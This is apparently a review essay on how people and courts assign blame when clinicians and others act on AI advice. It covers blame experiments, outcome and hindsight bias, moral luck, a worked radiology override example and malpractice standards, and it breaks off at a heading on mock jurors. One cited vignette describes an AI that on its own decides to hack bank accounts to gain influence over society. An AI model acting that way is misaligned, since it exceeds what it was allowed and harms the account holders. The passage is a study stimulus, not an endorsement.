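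One participant first gave the victim 10% of the blame, the company that deployed the AI 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. The second time, the participant divided the blame only among the victim (12%), the company (47%) and the user (41%). The user's share rose by 6 points but stayed the same relative to the victim's and the company's. Most participants who had blamed the AI moved some of its share to the user or the victim, and much of that movement was this kind of rescaling. In 26 of 95 cases, though, the user or the victim received more than rescaling can explain. The higher share that Nyilasy and colleagues found may similarly combine rescaling with a real judgment against the human.

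Carro and Lagnado avoided this problem by using separate scales, and their participants still blamed humans more than AIs for carrying out the same instruction. So the slider isn't the only reason people hold humans to a higher standard.

Some participants may also be rating role responsibility rather than blame. Someone who calls the bank employee "responsible" for the loans may mean only that the loans were the employee's job. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), which concerns advice to judges about bail, separates eight notions of responsibility, including whether the advisor's decision led to a new offense and whether the advisor should justify the advice. Punishment is less ambiguous, which may be another reason the source of the advice did not affect it.

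People also disagree about whether anyone can blame a machine. According to *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), people who think it's possible blame AI systems as much as other actors, while the rest don't blame them at all. An average across both groups therefore describes neither, and it depends on how many of each are in the sample. This split could explain why answers varied so much more when the employee in Nyilasy and colleagues' study worked with an AI.

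Blaming the AI more doesn't necessarily mean blaming the human less. *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021) found that participants blamed robots more than humans for giving the same moral advice, particularly advice to do nothing, for which blame ratings averaged 5.3 for robots and 3.4 for humans. Leib and colleagues found that AI advisors received slightly less responsibility than human ones. But in their experiment, each point given to the advisor was taken from the person who chose, whereas participants in the robot study rated the advisor's blame. *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) found that people see even basic driving assistants as sharing responsibility with the driver, though they strongly regard the assistants as tools.

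### Autonomy and control

If perceived autonomy explains these judgments, giving the AI more autonomy should reduce the blame on the human. Carro and Lagnado tested this more directly than Nyilasy and colleagues did. The human's blame fell from 87 to 50 when the AI, instead of the human, chose to hack the accounts. However, the human's intentions also changed, from ordering a theft to making an innocent request. In a further version, the AI chose the goal as well, deciding that money would increase its influence over society, and the human's blame stayed at 49. The change in intention therefore probably explains much of the earlier drop.

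In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, Liu and Li (2026) varied how much control a human reviewer had when working with an AI on a legal decision. Their 300 participants, aged 18 to 35, read about a decision that turned out to be inappropriate because mitigating information was given too little weight. The reviewer had worked with the AI in one of three ways, and participants rated from 1 to 7 how responsible the reviewer and the AI each were.

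| Role of the AI | Role of the human | Human's responsibility | AI's responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds and organizes documents | Assesses the evidence and makes the recommendation | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| Recommends, with reasons | Can inspect the evidence and revise or reject the recommendation | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Does most of the analysis | Mainly checks for obvious procedural errors, then confirms | 3.9 | 4.8 |

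Onlookers in Liu and Li's study adjusted responsibility to the reviewer's control, as they should if blame requires control. Because the story told them exactly how much the reviewer could do, this result is weaker evidence than it seems against Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, in which the nearest human absorbs the blame. People who read the first headlines about Air France Flight 447 didn't know what the instruments had shown the pilots. A moral crumple zone can form even among onlookers who would judge fairly with the facts, if those facts come out late or only in court.

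Liu and Li point out that their three stories changed the AI's abilities, the human's authority and the opportunities to intervene all at once, so nobody can tell which of these mattered most. The questions about how much control the reviewer had also repeated information already given in the stories. Every version involved an AI, so the study can't show whether the reviewer would have been held more responsible without one.

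### Whom clinicians and the public hold responsible

Unlike the experiments, in which participants judge a particular case, surveys usually ask who should answer for an AI's mistakes in general. Most respondents name the clinician.

Mihut, Pantea and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, surveyed 287 Romanian dentists, lawyers, forensic physicians and other people involved in health care. Respondents could choose more than one party to hold accountable for malpractice involving AI. Of these, 77% chose the treating clinician, 50% the developer and 28% the health-care institution. Coen, McCarthy and Anderson (2026), in *A Pilot Study of Junior Medical Officers in Sydney, Australia*, asked junior doctors who would be responsible if a patient came to harm:

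- 38% said the clinician alone;
- 24% said the clinician and the hospital;
- 21% said the clinician and the developer;
- 14% said the hospital and the developer;
- 3% said all three.

No respondent named the developer alone, and 86% included the clinician, even though the respondents were clinicians themselves. Only 30 doctors replied, so the exact figures mean little, but in both surveys the clinician comes first and usually shares responsibility with others.

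Surveys disagree about how far doctors accept blame for errors in AI-assisted care. *Large Language Models in Surgery*, a review, reports that the public is significantly more likely than physicians to hold physicians responsible for these errors. *From Assistance to Autonomy* adds that physicians more often point to developers and institutions. Doctors have an interest in saying so, but they also know better than the public how little influence they have over the software. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In* found no consensus in the research on who should be legally responsible. A study from Oman suggested that physicians and manufacturers should share liability, while an international survey put the main responsibility on physicians. Differences in national law and survey wording probably explain some of this variation.

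How prescribers divide responsibility in a specific case depends on whether a clinician had a chance to intervene. LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinician's Veto*, asked 136 American prescribers about a patient who has a serious reaction to a drug prescribed by an AI that issues prescriptions by itself. The prescribers rated the responsibility of five parties from 0 to 5. On average, they rated the organizations (the developer, the health system and the regulator) as more responsible than the individuals (the clinician and the patient). The gap was narrowest when the AI had reported low confidence and passed the case to a clinician, who agreed with the prescription.

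When a case is passed to a clinician, the AI goes back to advising instead of deciding, and the prescribers evidently thought that responsibility then returns to the clinician. They held the clinician slightly less responsible, by 0.16 points, when the AI had reported high confidence instead of low. That adjustment is sensible, because agreeing with a confident system that is usually right is a smaller failing than agreeing with one that has just reported low confidence.

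The comparison between organizations and individuals makes the clinician's share of the blame look smaller than it was, because patients pull down the average for individuals. Patients received the lowest ratings, even though they had consented to the AI. Most of the respondents came from a single university hospital system, and they had a stake in the answer. One of them wrote, "If providers are taking liability, they should be compensated."

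Interviews help explain what people mean when they name the doctor as responsible. Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 patients and 11 physicians in Belgium for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*. Patients consistently placed responsibility on the physician, and one said, "There has to be a physician behind it." This sounds more like a demand for someone who will answer for the diagnosis than a wish to punish doctors. Kiener thinks a careful doctor owes patients something close to this. Like Lawton and colleagues, the physicians worried about having to answer for software they could not modify or check.

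British health-care workers were similarly divided in *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*. Most agreed that clinicians should bear the ultimate responsibility, but they debated how far responsibility extends to developers and organizations. One doctor, who signs the treatment orders, wondered "how much of that blame falls on the developers". *Patient Concerns Regarding Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Care* reviewed studies in which patients were also unsure whether the developer, the hospital or the provider would be accountable for an AI's error.

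These opinions may change as people learn more about AI. Tsumura and Yamada (2025), in *Where Responsibility Lies in Human-AI decision making*, had 588 people judge cases in which help from an AI or a robot failed. Those who already knew something about the technology put more responsibility on the AI and on its developer or provider. If the pattern holds in medicine, a public that understands these systems better might ask more of the companies that make them. But people who know more about AI may also differ in other ways, so their knowledge may not have caused the difference.

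### What short written cases leave out

Almost all of the experimental evidence comes from vignettes, short written cases in which researchers change one or two details. This isolates the effect of each detail well, but the four main experiments on this question concern racial bias, bank loans, selfish choices and theft, not situations like the radiologist's. MIT's study included health care, but the decision there was also biased. None of the four tested how people judge a professional who tries to help a patient and makes an honest mistake after reading an AI's advice. Many participants may forgive such a mistake more readily than discrimination or hacking.

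Readers of a vignette also learn what the AI recommended and often how much control the human had, which people may dispute after a real accident. In a dispute over a missed bleed, the patient might not know that the hospital used an AI. The radiologist or the hospital would have to mention it, and listeners might take it as an excuse, while readers of a neutral description would see it as a relevant fact. Carro and Lagnado's results suggest that simply naming the developer can lower the blame on the user. A hospital that doesn't mention the software could therefore increase the blame on its own doctor without saying anything false.

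Readers of a vignette usually answer alone and within minutes. They don't see the injured person, hear an expert disagree, or have to persuade eleven other jurors. No one loses a job or a license because of their answers, and except for Leib and colleagues' judges, they risk nothing by being harsh. Mock-jury studies are a little closer to court because they ask whether a doctor acted reasonably, as *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* does with a case about a chemotherapy dose, but their participants are still reading about invented patients.

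Finally, participants in these studies judged only cases that ended badly, in which the bank's loans were discriminatory or mistaken, the accounts were robbed or the legal decision was inappropriate. Because they never judged the same conduct after a good result, some of the blame they gave the human may have been a reaction to the outcome.

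## How the outcome changes the verdict on the same decision

A radiologist overrides an AI's flag and reports no bleed. The report is forgotten if the patient recovers, but it may end up in a lawsuit if the patient did have a bleed. The radiologist made the same decision in both cases, so to measure the effect of the outcome alone, researchers have to show people one decision with two different endings.

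A bad result can distort people's judgment in two ways. A juror shows outcome bias if they accept that the chance of a bleed was only 17% but think the override was a bad decision because the patient died. Another juror shows hindsight bias if learning about the bleed makes them think it was more predictable than it was. Philosophers who write about moral luck ask whether the first juror might have a point, because a person might deserve more blame when something beyond their control goes wrong.

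### The same operation with two endings

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. The students gave his physician's decision to operate an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. They knew about the 8% risk, as the physician did, so they learned nothing new about the quality of the decision from the death.

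Each student rated both versions, spread apart in a list of 15 cases, and many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which probably hid part of the effect. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, showed 692 people one version each, which said only that the operation had succeeded or failed. The average rating was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a large difference of 1.1 standard deviations. The gap was smaller when the patient had chosen the operation, at 1.76 and 0.90, so people seem to forgive a patient's failed choice more readily than a physician's. In this study the average stayed above zero even after a failure, so people thought less of the decision but on the whole didn't call it wrong.

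Disapproving of outcome bias doesn't protect people from it. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their students whether the result should count, and seven said no. Those seven still gave higher ratings to successes, as did the four students who believed they had ignored the results. Only 44 of Aiyer and colleagues' participants said that the outcome shouldn't count, perhaps because some of the others took "the outcome" to include the possible results that the physician had to weigh beforehand. Those 44 also rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96). A juror who sincerely promises to ignore the result may therefore still be influenced by it.

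Baron and Hershey also found that people care about what would have happened otherwise. In another experiment, a man could take a sure $200 or an 80% chance of $300. When he took the $200, participants rated his choice 15.1 on a scale from −30 to 30 if the gamble would have lost, but 9.3 if it would have won. The researchers couldn't test this with medical cases, because people usually don't know how the other treatment would have turned out. An AI advisor makes the alternative easier to see. If a radiologist overrides an AI's flag and misses a bleed, everyone can see that following the flag would have been better, which would be less obvious if the radiologist had worked alone and had no advice to reject.

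### Hindsight bias

Baron and Hershey told participants the odds. In real disputes, people often have to estimate the odds themselves after learning what happened.

In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń studied how outcomes change people's judgments of the same decision, using ten experiments with 2,043 people. In one, a strawberry farmer houses her workers near a river that flooded two years earlier. She decides there will be no flood this year and spends the flood protection money on new kitchens. Some participants read that the river stayed low, and others that an unforeseen downpour flooded the houses, killing a worker and two children. Those who read about the deaths thought a flood had been more likely, that the farmer should have known about the risk, and that she deserved more blame and punishment.

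The flood seemed to raise blame mostly by changing people's beliefs about the risk. Once Kneer and Skoczeń accounted for the perceived odds and the farmer's perceived negligence, the flood had no significant further effect on blame. Kneer and Machery (2019), in *No luck for moral luck*, had also traced the effect of outcomes to perceived negligence and odds. But beliefs about risk explained only about a third of the flood's effect on punishment, and the rest came directly from the deaths. Similarly, Nobes (2023) found that people usually reserved heavy punishment for someone who had been negligent and had also caused harm.

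A flood is some evidence that the river was dangerous, so raising the odds after one may not be a mistake. To check, Kneer and Skoczeń showed 84 people both endings side by side, with two farmers who had made the same choice. About 80% rated both farmers as equally negligent, and about as many gave them odds within 5 points of each other on a scale from 0 to 100. Most blamed them equally, though average blame differed somewhat. Only 49% gave them the same punishment. So most people seem to think on reflection that the result shouldn't change the odds or the blame, but they disagree about punishment. A jury sees only the farmer whose workers died, so it never gets to make this comparison.

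Asking people to estimate the odds before they learned the result reduced hindsight bias only a little, and prompting them to imagine other outcomes didn't remove it either. Having an expert state the odds worked best, which is one reason a radiologist's lawyer might want jurors to hear an AI's error rates. Legal training doesn't seem to be enough to remove the bias. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarizes a 2016 article by Oeberst and Goeckenjan, who found that judges show hindsight bias when they assess negligence. Scans probably make the problem worse, because an expert witness who rereads one for a trial already knows there is a bleed to find.

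### Moral luck

Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who killed a child through no fault of his own. Nagel (1979), in *Moral Luck*, supposed instead that the driver hadn't had his brakes checked recently, and that this contributed to the death. The driver would then blame himself for killing the child. If no child had run into the road, he would have blamed himself only slightly for neglecting the brakes. But he was equally negligent either way, and he had no control over whether a child ran into the road.

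The puzzle comes from combining claims that each seem right:

1. People deserve blame only for what is under their control.
2. Two drivers who both neglect their brakes have the same control, whether or not a child runs out.
3. So they deserve the same blame.
4. But people blame the driver who kills a child much more, and this seems appropriate.

Nagel offered no solution. He agreed that holding people accountable for luck "seems irrational as a moral position", but noticed that the intuition returns as soon as the argument ends. Giving up the fourth claim doesn't solve the problem either, because a person's character and circumstances also depend on luck. If people could be blamed only for what doesn't depend on luck, there might be nothing to blame them for.

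Nagel argued that in some risky decisions, no choice can protect a person from later reproach. His examples include the Decembrists, who persuaded Russian troops to join a failed revolt in 1825 and bore some responsibility for the troops' punishment. If this applied to medicine, a radiologist could weigh the risks perfectly and still be to blame for a missed bleed. But unlike the Decembrists, who could have stayed at home, a radiologist has to report something, and every possible report carries a risk.

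Michael Zimmerman's answer fits the radiologist better. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) explains, he separates how much a person is responsible for from how responsible they are. Suppose two radiologists each sign off a scan after a glance, and only one of the patients has a bleed. The radiologist whose patient has the bleed is responsible for more, because there is an injury to answer for, but both are equally blameworthy. This matches what most of Kneer and Skoczeń's participants said when they saw the two farmers together.

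### What a bad outcome can fairly change

The best argument for counting outcomes is that they are evidence of how careful someone was. People rarely know this exactly, and careless people cause more harm. Baron and Hershey accept this argument, and their experiments show a bias only because participants already knew everything relevant.

An invented example illustrates how strong this evidence might be. Suppose that one reading in ten is careless, and that careless readings miss 60% of bleeds while careful ones miss 20%. Of 1,000 bleeds, careless readings would miss 60 and careful ones 180. So after a missed bleed, the chance that the radiologist was careless rises from 10% to 25%. That is a good reason to investigate, but three out of four radiologists who missed a bleed were careful. Once the hospital has established how long the radiologist looked at the scan and what they knew, the outcome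 adds little evidence.

Compensation is different because there must be a loss to repair. American law treats a negligent person who harms someone differently from one who harms nobody, which makes sense even if both were equally careless. Only the injured patient needs money for care, and that patient can be compensated without anyone deciding that the unlucky radiologist behaved worse.

There are also practical arguments for tying punishment to results. The philosopher Henning Jensen argued that everyone takes some risks, and that blaming people for every risk would demand an impossible standard of care. This is a reason to be lenient with careless people who do no harm, but it doesn't justify punishing careful people who were unlucky.

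Doctors who expect to be judged by results also have a reason to make decisions that merely look good afterwards, such as ordering pointless tests. In one of Baron and Hershey's cases, a woman has a 5% chance of a cancer, and she and her physician agree to treat it immediately only if the chance reaches 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers but give a false alarm in 20% of healthy patients. Even a positive result would raise the chance to only about 17%, so the test couldn't justify treatment and would expose her to needless cost and danger. When she turned out to have cancer, participants gave a physician who ordered the test 11.2 on the scale from −30 to 30, and one who rightly skipped it −9.3.

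A bad outcome is a fair reason to open an inquiry and compensate the patient, but once the inquiry has found out what the radiologist knew and did, the outcome should not add to the radiologist's blame.

### Credit and blame for an AI's warning

Longin and colleagues varied the outcome in their experiments on driving assistants. Their 746 participants read about a driver who reaches a junction in poor visibility while a car with right of way approaches. An AI assistant was either inactive or active, and the driver either crashed or avoided a crash. Participants rated how responsible the driver and the AI were on a scale from −100 to 100.

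| | Crash | Crash avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's rating with the AI active instead of inactive | 28 points lower | 43 points lower |
| AI's rating when active instead of inactive | 47 points higher | 137 points higher |
| Driver compared with the active AI | Driver 68 points higher | About equal |

The active AI's rating was 86 points higher when the driver avoided the crash than when they crashed, while the driver's rating barely changed. The AI therefore got an equal share of the credit but much less of the blame. If onlookers treat doctors the same way, a hospital's AI will get much of the credit for the bleeds it helps to find, and the radiologist will still get most of the blame for the ones they both miss.

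Longin and colleagues call this an outcome bias, but it might be partly reasonable. If readers assumed that the assistant gave a good warning both times, it helped to prevent one crash and did nothing to cause the other. Longin and colleagues also cite earlier research by Palmeira and others, who found that human advisors, too, get more credit than blame.

A follow-up with 194 people replaced the AI with a mechanical warning system, using only the version with a crash. The mechanical system's rating didn't rise when it was active, so people seem to assign an AI some responsibility that they don't assign an ordinary machine, even though they regard both as tools. It is less clear that only an AI reduces the driver's responsibility. The driver's rating was 17 points lower when the mechanical system was active, compared with 28 points for the AI. The 17-point drop wasn't significant in the main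 analysis, but the follow-up had only half as many participants as the AI version with a crash.

Outcomes also affect how much people trust an advisor. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, gave 75 people 40 memory tests in which they had to pick the image they had seen before. Participants chose an image, saw an automated aid's recommendation, chose again and learned whether they were right. When the aid was wrong, their trust in it fell further if their final answer was also wrong, even though the aid's mistake was no worse. But the researchers didn't control the outcome, which depended on each person's choice, so some of the lost trust may reflect the experience of having followed bad advice.

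### Regret after following or rejecting advice

Decision makers judge their own choices too. In *AI Advisor or Human Expert?*, Stachowicz and Idzikowska asked 212 people to imagine buying plane tickets, buying a winter jacket and investing in shares. The person in each story followed or rejected advice from an AI or a human expert. Every story ended badly, and the person learned that they had either followed wrong advice or rejected right advice.

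The researchers expected people to feel more regret after following a human expert's bad advice than an AI's, but didn't find this. On a scale from 1 to 5, regret averaged 4.10 after following the AI and 3.96 after following the expert. After rejecting advice, it averaged 3.93 for the AI and 4.07 for the expert. Neither difference was significant, though the reversal between them was borderline significant. People's answers to the questions measuring regret also weren't very consistent with one another, so the study is weak evidence that the source of the advice matters.

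People also regretted rejecting good advice about as much as following bad advice. By contrast, the judges in Leib and colleagues' experiment punished people more for selfish choices that went against generous advice than for those that followed selfish advice. A radiologist may therefore feel about as bad after following a wrong flag as after overriding a correct one, but face harsher criticism for overriding the correct one. The comparison is loose because one study concerned regret over purchases and the other punishment for selfishness.

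Advice that turned out wrong made people much less willing to use the same source again. Willingness averaged 1.95 out of 5 after wrong advice was followed and 3.75 after right advice was rejected. One wrong forecast of a ticket price is weak evidence of how good an advisor is, so this looks like an overreaction. None of the stories had a good result, so the study can't show how one would have affected anyone.

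### An override that is right five times in six

In this invented example, a hospital scans 10,000 patients and 500 of them (5%) have a bleed. The AI flags 90% of the bleeds and wrongly flags 5% of the other patients. That makes 450 correct flags and 475 false ones, so its false discovery rate, the share of flags that are wrong, is about 51%. The radiologist catches 80% of bleeds and wrongly sees one in 5% of patients who have none. Assume that the radiologist's errors are independent of the AI's. The 925 flagged patients then divide as follows:

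| Radiologist's reading of a flagged scan | Patient has a bleed | Patient has no bleed |
|---|---|---|
| Sees a bleed and follows the flag | 360 | 24 |
| Sees no bleed and overrides the flag | 90 | 451 |

The radiologist overrides 541 flags, and 90 of those patients have a bleed, so about 17% of the overrides are wrong.

The 451 patients whom the radiologist rightly cleared have no reason to complain about the reading. Apart from the few whom t-PA harms anyway, every lawsuit over an override comes from the 90 wrongly cleared. A lawyer who saw only those cases would see the radiologist override a correct AI flag every time, even though most of the AI's flags are false. Baron and Hershey similarly point out that governments don't usually hold inquiries into policies that turned out well. The hospital could correct the lawyer's impression by showing the court the 451 correct overrides, if it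 had kept a record of them.

### When a 17% risk is too high

Overriding the AI can be a bad decision even if the override is right five times in six, because a flag that is probably false can still be an important warning. If the radiologist worked without an AI and reported no bleed, the report would be wrong about 1.1% of the time. After a flag, the same report is wrong 17% of the time, about fifteen times as often.

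Whether 17% is acceptable depends on what is at stake. Let L be the harm of giving t-PA to a patient with a bleed, and W the harm of withholding it from a patient who needs it. If everyone without a bleed needs the drug, reporting no bleed is the better bet only if

0.17 × L < 0.83 × W

which means that L must be less than about five times W. If giving the drug to a bleeding patient is ten times as bad as withholding it, the radiologist should not have cleared the patient, and a critic can call the override negligent without any hindsight. If it is only twice as bad, the override was right, even for the 90 patients whom it harmed. The woman in Baron and Hershey's cancer case would also have had a 17% chance of disease after a positive test, but she and her physician had agreed that anything under 20% was a reason to wait.

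The radiologist can also ask a colleague to look. If the colleague would find half of the bleeds that the radiologist missed, checking all 541 overrides would catch 45 bleeds, or one for every 12 scans. Every minute of delay harms stroke patients, but a quick second look seems worth the delay at that rate.

A radiologist who always trusts their own reading over the AI's flag will miss 100 of the 500 bleeds, as many as without the AI. One who reports a bleed whenever they see one or the AI flags one will miss only 10, but will wrongly report a bleed in 926 patients instead of 475. The AI can only help if the radiologist sometimes defers to it, and a hospital that buys one should decide when radiologists should do so.

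The 17% also depends on the assumption that the AI's errors and the radiologist's errors are independent. If the AI mostly catches obvious bleeds, the radiologist will catch a larger share of those than of bleeds overall. For example, if the radiologist saw 88% of the flagged bleeds instead of 80%, the chance of a bleed after an override would fall to about 11%. A hospital would need to measure this chance directly rather than calculate it from the two separate error rates.

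Whatever the right threshold is, it applies to all 541 overrides. If it was negligent to skip a second look before clearing the 90 patients who had a bleed, it was just as negligent to skip one before clearing the 451 who did not. A critic who objects only to the 90 is judging the outcome rather than what the radiologist knew.

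## When following or overriding AI advice is negligent

In principle, courts judge doctors by what they knew and did, regardless of what happened to the patient. *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, by Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, calls it a basic rule of malpractice law that a bad outcome doesn't necessarily mean there was malpractice. An injured patient has to show that the doctor was careless, which depends on what a careful doctor would have done with the AI's advice. Lawyers disagree about what that is, and courts have so far given little guidance.

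### What a patient has to prove

A malpractice claim has four parts: duty, breach, causation and harm. In the stroke case, duty and harm are simple, since the radiologist owed the patient a careful reading and the patient has irreversible brain damage. For causation, the patient has to show that the mistaken report more likely than not led to the injury. This is plausible because the physician gave t-PA on the basis that the report ruled out a bleed. The radiologist's lawyer could reply that the bleed alone would have done some of the damage. Most of the argument would be about breach, meaning whether the reading fell below the standard of care, which is what a reasonably careful radiologist would have done in the circumstances.

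A patient can prove a breach more easily when the doctor overrode correct AI advice, because the patient can point to the advice as evidence that the problem was visible at the time. If the doctor followed wrong advice, the patient has to find some other sign that a careful doctor would have noticed.

American lawyers prove the standard of care mainly through expert witnesses. Froomkin and colleagues cite a 1971 Oregon ruling that a patient generally can't prove professional negligence without one. Each side hires its own experts, and a lay jury decides whom to believe. Courts once compared doctors only with others in the same or a similar community, but they now usually compare specialists with the rest of their specialty nationwide. States differ on how much doctors' usual practice matters. In some, doctors have a strong defense if they did what most of their colleagues do. In others, the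 test is what a reasonable physician would have done, so a jury can find a whole specialty careless. Almost half of the states used the second test by 2009.

German judges take a more active part, according to *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. They routinely appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion is often decisive. The parties can bring in their own experts, whose opinions usually carry less weight.

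English courts also defer to doctors, within limits. The main test comes from *Bolam*, a 1957 case about a patient severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy without relaxant drugs (Berz, 2026, *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*). Under this test, a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what the doctor did, even if other doctors would have acted differently. A 1997 ruling, *Bolitho*, added that the opinion must have a logical basis.

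### Eight scenarios

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) examines how American law would probably treat a doctor who receives an AI's recommendation. Its eight scenarios differ in whether the AI recommends standard care, whether that recommendation is right for the patient, and whether the doctor follows it. The table applies them to a woman with ovarian cancer. The standard dose of her chemotherapy drug is 900 mg every three weeks, and the alternative is 4,500 mg.

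| AI recommends | Right dose for her | Doctor's response | Result | Doctor liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Standard | Follows | No injury | No |
| Standard dose | Standard | Overrides, gives high dose | Injury | Probably |
| Standard dose | High | Follows | Injury | No |
| Standard dose | High | Overrides, gives high dose | No injury | No |
| High dose | High | Follows | No injury | No |
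| High dose | High | Overrides, gives standard dose | Injury | No |
| High dose | Standard | Follows | Injury | Probably |
| High dose | Standard | Overrides, gives standard dose | No injury | No |

The doctor is liable only after giving a nonstandard dose that injures the patient, whatever the AI recommended. Ridley's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* quotes the conclusion that the "safest" way to use medical AI, in terms of liability, is to confirm what the doctor already planned to do. Sara Gerke, one of the three lawyers, still called this the safest approach in an October interview with Medical Economics (2025).

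This protection for doctors harms some patients. In the sixth row, the AI was right that the woman needed the high dose, but the doctor ignored it, and she has no claim. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2021), in *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability*, warn that doctors who face liability whenever they depart from standard practice are likely to reject an AI's surprising recommendations even when these are correct.

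The table works best when everyone knows what standard care is, as with the standard dose of a drug. Whether a scan shows a bleed has no standard answer. For a radiologist, standard care means reading the scan carefully, and what counts as careful depends on the circumstances, including whether the AI flagged the scan. In the hospital from the last section, a report of no bleed was wrong about 1% of the time when the radiologist worked alone and 17% of the time after a flag. A radiologist who gives a flagged scan no more attention than any other could therefore be careless even if nobody thinks standard care includes obeying the AI.

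Berz mentions a 1999 English case, *Marriott v West Midlands HA*, that supports this reasoning. The chance of serious harm was small but enough to make the decision not to refer the patient logically indefensible.

### Whether the AI can become the standard

Froomkin and colleagues predicted in 2019 that malpractice law will eventually require doctors to use AI for some kind of diagnosis, because American courts have long expected professions to keep up with technology. They assume that an AI will first become measurably better than doctors at that kind of diagnosis, making fewer errors of one type without making more of the other.

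One precedent for finding it negligent not to use a new device is a 1932 ruling about the *T.J. Hooper*, a tugboat that sailed the Atlantic coast without a working radio and so missed storm warnings. Tugboats didn't generally carry radios, but the judge, Learned Hand, held that a whole trade may be too slow to adopt a useful device. Courts had come to treat X-rays similarly. In 1910 a court in Washington state heard that doctors used them only as an extreme precaution, and held that failing to take one didn't by itself prove a doctor negligent. By 1928 a court in Oregon accepted that failing to X-ray an injured eye could be enough to establish negligence unless the doctor had a good answer.

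Froomkin and colleagues think courts could accept AI as the standard of care at least as quickly as they accept large machines that hospitals have to buy. A hospital can send a scan to software running elsewhere, so it can't easily plead cost or lack of equipment. Once the AI is the standard, doctors who rely on it are safer from liability than doctors who don't. A physician who overrides a much better machine takes "a terrible malpractice risk".

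Some precedents are discouraging. Early studies suggested that electronic monitoring of babies' heartbeats during labor would halve deaths, cerebral palsy and intellectual disability. Monitoring became the standard of care, and patients kept winning lawsuits over it even after later studies undermined those predictions. In 1974 Washington's highest court held that eye doctors should have given a young patient a cheap glaucoma test that their profession didn't routinely give to people under 40. No other court followed that decision directly.

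Froomkin and colleagues accept that a doctor can be negligent for following an AI whose diagnosis is plainly absurd, and that a doctor who believes the AI is wrong has a duty to step in. But overriding the AI also exposes doctors to the most liability if they are mistaken. Partly for this reason, Froomkin and colleagues want to change the standard of care to require meaningful participation by a human doctor, even if an AI alone would do as well.

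Berz argues that an AI's better average performance isn't enough to create a duty to follow it. One of her arguments is that an AI that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular doctor. That is true, but it fits awkwardly with the rest of negligence law, which holds everyone to a common standard so that courts don't have to assess each person's abilities. An exceptional radiologist may well be right to trust their own reading over the AI's, but they should be able to show that their past overrides were usually correct, which many doctors who think they are exceptional won't be able to do.

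Her other argument is stronger. An AI can improve results overall while doing worse for patients with rare conditions or from groups underrepresented in its training data. If courts treated average performance as decisive, a doctor who noticed that a patient belonged to one of these groups would take a legal risk by overriding the AI.

Berz would instead recognize a duty to follow an AI's advice only under certain conditions. The doctor's use of the tool must be lawful and suitable for the patient. A body that issues clinical guidelines, such as England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), must have endorsed the tool. The doctor must also be able to understand in clinical terms why the AI made the recommendation. If these conditions are met, a doctor who departs from the advice needs a reason grounded in the patient's case or a known weakness of the tool. Berz also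 says that "mere unease" does not justify declining to use an endorsed tool at all.

The condition about understanding is the most doubtful, because a good track record can be reason enough to rely on an AI, as it can with drugs that nobody can fully explain. Explanations can also mislead, as they did the laypeople in Orson Xu's skin-image experiments, and Berz herself notes that tools for explaining an AI's output may overwhelm doctors.

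In practice, Berz disagrees with Froomkin and colleagues mostly about timing. Both expect doctors to need a good reason to override an AI once the profession has adopted it. They differ over the years before that, when studies show that the AI is better but no guideline recommends it. Gerke told Medical Economics (2025) that AI isn't yet part of the standard of care but may be soon. In states where custom is a defense, doctors can probably wait until their colleagues adopt the AI. Elsewhere, a good expert witness with a good study might persuade a jury that waiting was careless.

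### When following the AI is careless

Berz imagines a doctor who uses an AI to detect brain tumors early. The AI misses a tumor, the doctor doesn't investigate further, and by the time anyone finds it the harm is irreversible. If NICE had recommended the tool, the doctor's reliance on it would ordinarily count as reasonable. The doctor could lose this protection, for example by using the tool on a kind of patient it wasn't designed for, or by ignoring symptoms or lab results that suggested a tumor. When a mistake could be fatal and the AI gives no discernible reason for its output, the doctor may also have to check it by conventional means.

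A radiologist who skims a scan because a brain-bleed detector flagged nothing has a poor excuse, since the detector's maker may have warned against using it to rule out a bleed. Berz adds that software that only sorts a radiologist's queue can't relieve the radiologist of responsibility for what the software misses. The radiologist's best defense would be to show that they read the scan carefully anyway.

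A doctor can also follow the AI's output but misunderstand it. Berz gives the example of a routine mammogram for a woman with no symptoms in a population where 1% of women have breast cancer. The test detects 90% of cancers and gives a false alarm for 9% of healthy women. A radiologist who sees a positive result might tell her that she probably has cancer, when the chance is only about 9%. If the woman then had unnecessary surgery, the fault would lie with the radiologist's interpretation, since the test performed as expected.

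Froomkin and colleagues expect hospitals to give doctors more and more AI diagnoses to check, until the doctors can catch little more than obvious blunders. The doctors would probably still be just as liable, which would make them crumple zones, people who take the blame for errors they had little chance to prevent.

### Mock jurors and a chemotherapy dose

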